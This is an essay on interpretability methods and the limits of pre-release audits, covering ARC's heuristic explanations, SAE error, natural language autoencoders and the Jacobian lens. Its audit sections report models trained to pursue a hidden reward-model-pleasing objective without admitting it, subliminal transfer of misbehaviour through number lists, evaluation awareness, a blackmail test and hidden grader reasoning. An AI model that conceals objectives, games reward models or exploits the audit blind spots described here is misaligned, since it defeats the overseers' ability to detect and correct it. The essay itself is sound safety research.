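The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes best-guess estimates instead of worst-case proofs. To build a heuristic explanation, a researcher assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate. Mathematicians similarly estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved but is sensible to assume until someone finds a pattern. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gave a first definition of such estimates and left their full formalisation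 as an open problem.

ARC compares heuristic explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE, although its gates look random. With no explanation, the right output on each of the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a correct guess of a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Each fact in an explanation also adds some bits, because it could have been otherwise.

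| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last line explains everything because one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true. The NOT pattern barely helps by itself, but the final explanation depends on it.

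This count depends on which gates are considered possible, though not on their names. Specifying an OR gate takes one bit if the only options are AND and OR, but four if all sixteen two-input gates are equally likely. A preference for familiar parts could therefore return when someone chooses which options to count.

ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm uses it to estimate some quantity, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tries to find one. An algorithm given the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million tries in all, and multiply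 them.

ARC hopes that finding such an explanation would take no more computation than training the network did. So far, the results are for very small or random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs. The method relies on the weights being random, so it doesn't yet work for trained networks. *Low probability estimation* reports that, on small language models with one to four layers, methods using the model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than the best methods that didn't use them. An ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. The group also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the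 property that is supposed to distinguish its estimates from sampling.

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly networks get harder to explain as they grow. The researchers more or less fully understand a trained network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. They found readable formulas for five of its sixteen neurons, such as "the largest number so far". They then extended the idea to build their own 22-neuron network, which was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they haven't managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their own, so they have only partial evidence that the trained network uses their clean algorithm.

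### The defence of legibility

**Explanations are for people.** A person who can't follow an explanation can't object to it, act on it or notice what is wrong with it. In the United States, lenders who refuse someone credit have to state their principal reasons, and a file of weights would be no use to the applicant. Researchers also need a readable account, because an algorithm's estimate only answers the question someone gave the algorithm. A person who reads "the model relies on the patient's postcode" may see a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

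All of this is right, and it is reason enough to choose the more legible of two equally faithful explanations when people have to use one. But legibility doesn't make an explanation more likely to be true, and the applicant also needs the stated reasons to be the real ones.

**Models trained on human data probably work in human ways.** If so, a legible explanation is more likely to be true, so this consideration can in principle break a tie. When two explanations predict the same results on every test, the tests don't change their relative odds. Someone who started out thinking the legible one was three times as likely as its rival should still think so. Such a starting preference is reasonable for language models, because their training text is full of the distinctions people make.

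The preference should be weaker for textbook algorithms than for familiar concepts, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, didn't carry the one.

Comparing explanations one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the legible explanation has a 30% probability and a hundred alien ones share the other 70% equally. The legible one is over forty times as likely as any single rival, but it is still probably wrong. Researchers who have to bet on one explanation should bet on the legible one, but they shouldn't report that the network works that way.

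**Readable claims are easier to refute.** In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internals are useful for fixing it only if a test could prove them wrong. They describe a neuron in a translation model that makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Once these possibilities have names, anyone can think of testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job, which two unnamed directions would not suggest.

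Readable names are a real advantage here, particularly because they let people outside the research team propose tests. But a claim can be refuted without them if it makes a definite prediction. "This neuron switches on when 0.3 times the first input exceeds 0.7 times the second" is hard to picture but very easy to refute. Many readable labels are easy to picture but hard to refute. If a feature labelled "formal language" is active on a joke about lawyers, someone defending the label can say that the joke was rather formal. Lee and colleagues also point out that steering with many features has side effects or works only on some inputs, problems that a clear name does not prevent.

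Names also affect which tests people try. A person who reads "doctor" will try sentences about nurses and lawyers, but probably not sentences of a particular length. In any case, failed attempts to refute a claim are evidence for it, but being easy to refute is not.

### Declaring legibility as a purpose

The defence succeeds as long as legibility is a stated purpose. A paper could report that three explanations passed the same tests and that it presents one of them because doctors can use it. Readers would then know that rivals exist and why they are seeing this explanation. The claim that the network "uses" the readable algorithm is stronger and needs evidence that the rivals fail somewhere.

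Tests of faithfulness also involve choosing by purpose, which makes doing so for legibility less of a concession. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations of a decision in opposite orders. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with high debt or missed payments, and an applicant has both. The explanation "high debt" passes one test, because the model still refuses when given only the debt, but fails another, because the missed payments still lead to a refusal when the debt is removed. The appropriate test depends on whether the applicant wants to know what was enough for a refusal or what to change. The paper argues that evaluators should state such choices and justify them by the setting, and the same rule would suit legibility.

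Researchers could test whether legibility is evidence that an explanation is true. They would collect about 200 pairs of explanations, each pair equally faithful on the existing tests, and have people rate which is more legible before anyone runs new tests. They would then check which explanation in each pair is more faithful under new kinds of intervention and input. If legibility were irrelevant to truth, the more legible explanation would do better in about half the pairs, give or take seven percentage points. A rate of 60% would show that legibility carries some information about the network and how much weight to give it. The pairs would have to include explanations that no person proposed, since otherwise the test would only compare human ideas with each other.

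## What could an audit miss if it only looks for what people can name?

Auditors who examine a language model before its release have good reason to want legible explanations, because others must be able to act on their verdict, such as "we found no sign of deception". But a verdict in familiar words covers only the computation the auditors could put into words, and readers may take it to cover the whole model. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

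### From question to verdict

An audit usually begins with a list of concerns. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring relies on categories people can specify, such as deception, manipulation and power seeking. Auditors won't test for a tendency that fits none of these categories, just as a hand-written list of candidate algorithms leaves out the ones nobody thought of.

The auditors must then choose which features to examine, since a dictionary may hold millions. If they search the labels for words like "lie" and "trick", they won't find a feature that has no label or one whose label doesn't describe what it does. The SAE also never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Its error, h − ĥ, has no label because it belongs to no feature, but the later layers of the original model still receive it.

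Auditors can measure some of these losses. As an illustration, suppose a model refuses 70% of a certain kind of request. When the auditors replace one layer's activations with their average, it refuses only 20%, so the information in that layer accounts for 50 percentage points. They then restore part of the layer at a time:

| What the layer contains | Refusals | Share of the 50-point effect |
|---|---|---|
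| Average activations | 20% | 0% |
| Only the features with useful labels | 44% | 48% |
| The whole dictionary's reconstruction | 60% | 80% |
| The original activations | 70% | 100% |

The dictionary carries 80% of the effect, and 60% of that passes through features with useful labels, so the auditors have accounted for 48% of the effect (0.8 × 0.6). Another 32% passes through features they can't usefully describe, and the remaining 20% lies outside the dictionary. If they examined only some of the labelled features, and those carry three quarters of the labelled effect, they have accounted for only 36%.

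Even this sum can make the dictionary look better than it is, because it uses net effects. The missing 10 points might combine some parts that raise refusals by 25 points with others that lower them by 15. On a different kind of request, where only the second group is active, the error would matter more and would be in the opposite direction.

### A hidden objective with a name

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whole audits on a model with a planted objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected to score highly with a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people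 to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting it.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. This is encouraging for audits with full access, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

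Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave a similar task to auditing agents, which are language models with research tools. Agents that could search only the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to have started.

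SAEs had a related weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the planted documents, but failed with one trained without them. In their own tests, an SAE trained on general text produced features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. An SAE may therefore work partly as a tool for finding incriminating documents, and only if its training data included them.

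The planted objective was an easy target. A short English phrase describes it, and documents in the training data explain it in those words. The organisers also knew the right answer, so they could tell the teams whether they had found it. A tendency that developers produce by accident may have none of these features. For example, a model might learn from ratings during training to favour some mixture of length, tone and layout that nobody has named. No document would describe the mixture, each part of it would look harmless, and the auditors wouldn't know when to stop looking.

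Researchers could make the exercise harder by planting a tendency that follows an arbitrary formula over several properties of the text and has no short description in English. They should also include ordinary models with nothing planted in them. All four teams examined the same altered model, so we can't tell from their results how often auditors would report a hidden objective that doesn't exist.

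### The error that the dictionary leaves

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE error is partly predictable, so auditors have less reason to ignore it than if it were random noise. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

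These results make it risky to assume that a bigger dictionary will cover everything. Some of the linearly predictable error may come from features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. The rest of the error seemed to contain fewer such features, and SAEs trained on it did worse. But when Engels and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, this part still caused its proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

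None of this shows that the error contains concepts people lack. It could be familiar information stored in a form that a sum of directions describes badly. But because the error's size is so predictable, auditors can at least find out in advance which passages their dictionary covers poorly and avoid basing a verdict on them.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Reading the training data wouldn't always help either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that favoured owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. When the teacher had been trained to behave badly, its number lists passed on more worrying traits as well.

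The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry no general message about owls which any reader could learn to decode. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect transfer between models with the same starting parameters. For squared error, the main step is short. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and

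Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. This covers only one small step, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will pass. But nothing in it requires the examples to mention the trait.

The trait has a simple name here, and anyone who asks the student about its favourite animal will find it. An audit would miss how the trait reached the student, because an inspector who reads the training data for suspicious content sees only numbers. A record of which model generated each dataset would help, because auditors could then test the student for that model's known faults.

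### Tools that answer in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a paragraph of English, instead of labelling features one at a time. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original.

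Nothing in that objective requires readable text. The descriptions are readable because both models first train on summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. In Anthropic's NLAs, the descriptions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The other 20% to 40% directly measures what the English descriptions lose, but it doesn't show what the missing part contains or whether the model uses it.

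The recovered part needs caution too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Descriptions also often include false claims about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several positions in the text. But they could check this only for claims about the text, and auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning.

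Even so, NLAs seem useful for audits. In the exercise with the planted objective, agents without access to the training data could find the objective with an NLA but not with the SAE. The result depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers put the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they put an NLA two thirds of the way through, as they did for their other Claude models, its explanations often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen the later layer.

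The same researchers used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness, or signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They marked a transcript as "aware" if the description of any of 50 sampled positions mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they marked more than 5% of transcripts as aware, compared with 4% of a set of real coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way.

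In one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's own text revealed awareness of being tested more often than the NLA did. This is partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a long answer. But even the descriptions from positions right next to the model's explicit remark didn't mention a test. So the NLA can miss content that people can name, even when the model has just put it into words.

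In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested what information NLA descriptions capture and what they miss. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that NLAs can bring out information a model holds but can't report.

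All the scores rose early in training, but after about 100 steps two of them began to fall, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One measured whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem, and the other whether they revealed a book's period. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction. If so, better reconstruction doesn't reliably indicate a better audit tool.

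A description might omit information because the activation doesn't contain it, because training doesn't reward mentioning it, or because the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it yet. It might also omit a concept because the concept has no name. An auditor who sees only the description can't tell which reason applies, so a description that mentions nothing worrying is weak evidence that the model is safe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the concern that a regulator who believes these tools reveal a model's "true thoughts" might treat such a description as exoneration.

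### What a model can use without saying it

A different tool gives more direct evidence about computation that doesn't reach words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation h tends to make a model produce, now or later. It ranks the words by the scores

W · norm(J h)

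where J is the average effect of a small change in this layer on the final layer, taken over a thousand prompts and many positions. W is the model's usual conversion from final activations to words, and norm rescales the numbers. The researchers call the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express its J-space component.

That component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, but it had large effects. The researchers took the direction for a concept, such as a sport the model was thinking of, and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. Replacing it with the inside part of another concept's direction brought that other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the outside part did so in 5%. Variance is therefore a poor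 guide to how much an audit has covered, and the percentages for NLAs and SAEs need the same caution.

The lens also missed information that the model was using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of even length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

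That last result is less informative than it looks, since there were hardly any number directions to swap while the model was only continuing the text. An experiment with Spanish passages avoids this problem, because the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout throughout. When the model was asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, the same swap left it writing fluent Spanish. So a word can appear in the readout without playing any part in what the model is doing, and the model can act on information that never appears there.

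The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need two steps of reasoning but was essentially unchanged on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. Anthropic states that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

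This makes the lens better suited to auditing deliberate, multi-step reasoning than quick classification. A model that screens job applications might mark people down for their writing style much as it judges sentiment, without any revealing word having to appear. Nobody has tested that case. The study offers some reassurance, because the SAE features outside the J-space mostly involved syntax and other bookkeeping. But that finding depends on being able to describe the features, so it is least reliable for the ones that are hardest to name.

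Line length and Spanish are ordinary human concepts, so these gaps can arise even when the model isn't using concepts foreign to people. The gaps may come partly from the tool. The basic lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can express, and a model may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't match the directions for number words.

### Current practice

Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of several recent models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions showed apparent reasoning about a grader, none of which appeared in the model's output. Bazzani and Mossing report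 a similar finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

In the Russian case, the auditors used the description as a clue and then found independent evidence for it, which seems the right way to use these tools. All of these findings involve concepts that people already have, such as a grader or a user's native language. We would expect such findings from tools that return words, so we can't tell from them how much the audits missed.

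### What goes into the regulator's file

Even a finding in plain words may depend on who did the analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale used different published choices of method to produce 7,561 circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, and asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

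A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible statements, based on which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. If N is the number of circuits and n the number that led to a given statement, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over the nine statements. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, and had a share of 41.1%. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit concentrated in the late layers. Making everyone use the same measure of a circuit's performance, the choice that mattered most, would only reduce the disagreement to 59.4%.

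The headline figure probably overstates the problem. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, so a careful analyst wouldn't report one. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. But random sets of connections of those sizes also all led to a single statement, so we can learn little about GPT-2 from the circuits' agreement.

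The circuits in between, with 100 to 2,000 connections, are more informative. Pairs of the same size disagreed 43% to 58% of the time, which is still far too often for a regulator to rely on one analyst's account. Nobody yet knows whether larger models would give more stable results.

### Remedies

Auditors could report how much of a behaviour's effect they haven't explained. In the refusal example, they would write that they found no sign of deception in features carrying 48% of the effect, that 32% passed through features they couldn't describe, and that 20% lay outside the dictionary. This takes little extra work once the dictionary exists and shows readers how much of the effect the verdict doesn't cover, but it works only for behaviours that somebody thought to measure.

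The same method can also find cases that nobody thought of. Auditors could run the model on ordinary text with only the usefully labelled features in place, and record where its predictions change most. This would give them a short list of passages to examine where unlabelled computation matters, even if they don't know what it does.

Providers could also test rival explanations before filing one. Mahale proposes that a provider list the defensible ways to do the analysis, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share of them agree. Even the loosest standard in the study required 80% agreement. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which method was right. But a provider could pass by filing a vaguer statement, such as "the model processes the names and then chooses one," which would probably get full agreement. The rule should also require that each circuit performs the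 task and that the statement predicts the result of a new intervention. Even then, the methods may agree only because they all miss the same thing.

Another approach is to flag unusual activations without naming them. Auditors record activations on a large set of ordinary inputs, then measure how far each new one lies from the usual pattern. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

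where μ is the average activation and Σ records how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1, d² is about 1.05. If one is 1 and the other −1, d² is 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. An auditor can detect that the usual relationship has broken down without knowing what either activation represents.

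As with labels for rare features, false alarms could easily far outnumber real ones. If one conversation in 100,000 involves an unusual mechanism, a detector that flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the rest raises over 1,000 false alarms for every real one. The auditors would need a much stricter threshold or a further test, such as checking whether removing the unusual part of the activation changes the output.

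The choice of reference set also matters. The model with the planted objective put its biases into ordinary answers, so a detector that learned from those answers would treat the biases as normal. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself might work better, although most of the differences would be changes the developers intended. Someone would still have to examine the remaining cases and might not be able to say what they have in common. The audit report can list them anyway, with the inputs that produce them and the measured effect of removing them, so other people can look for an explanation.
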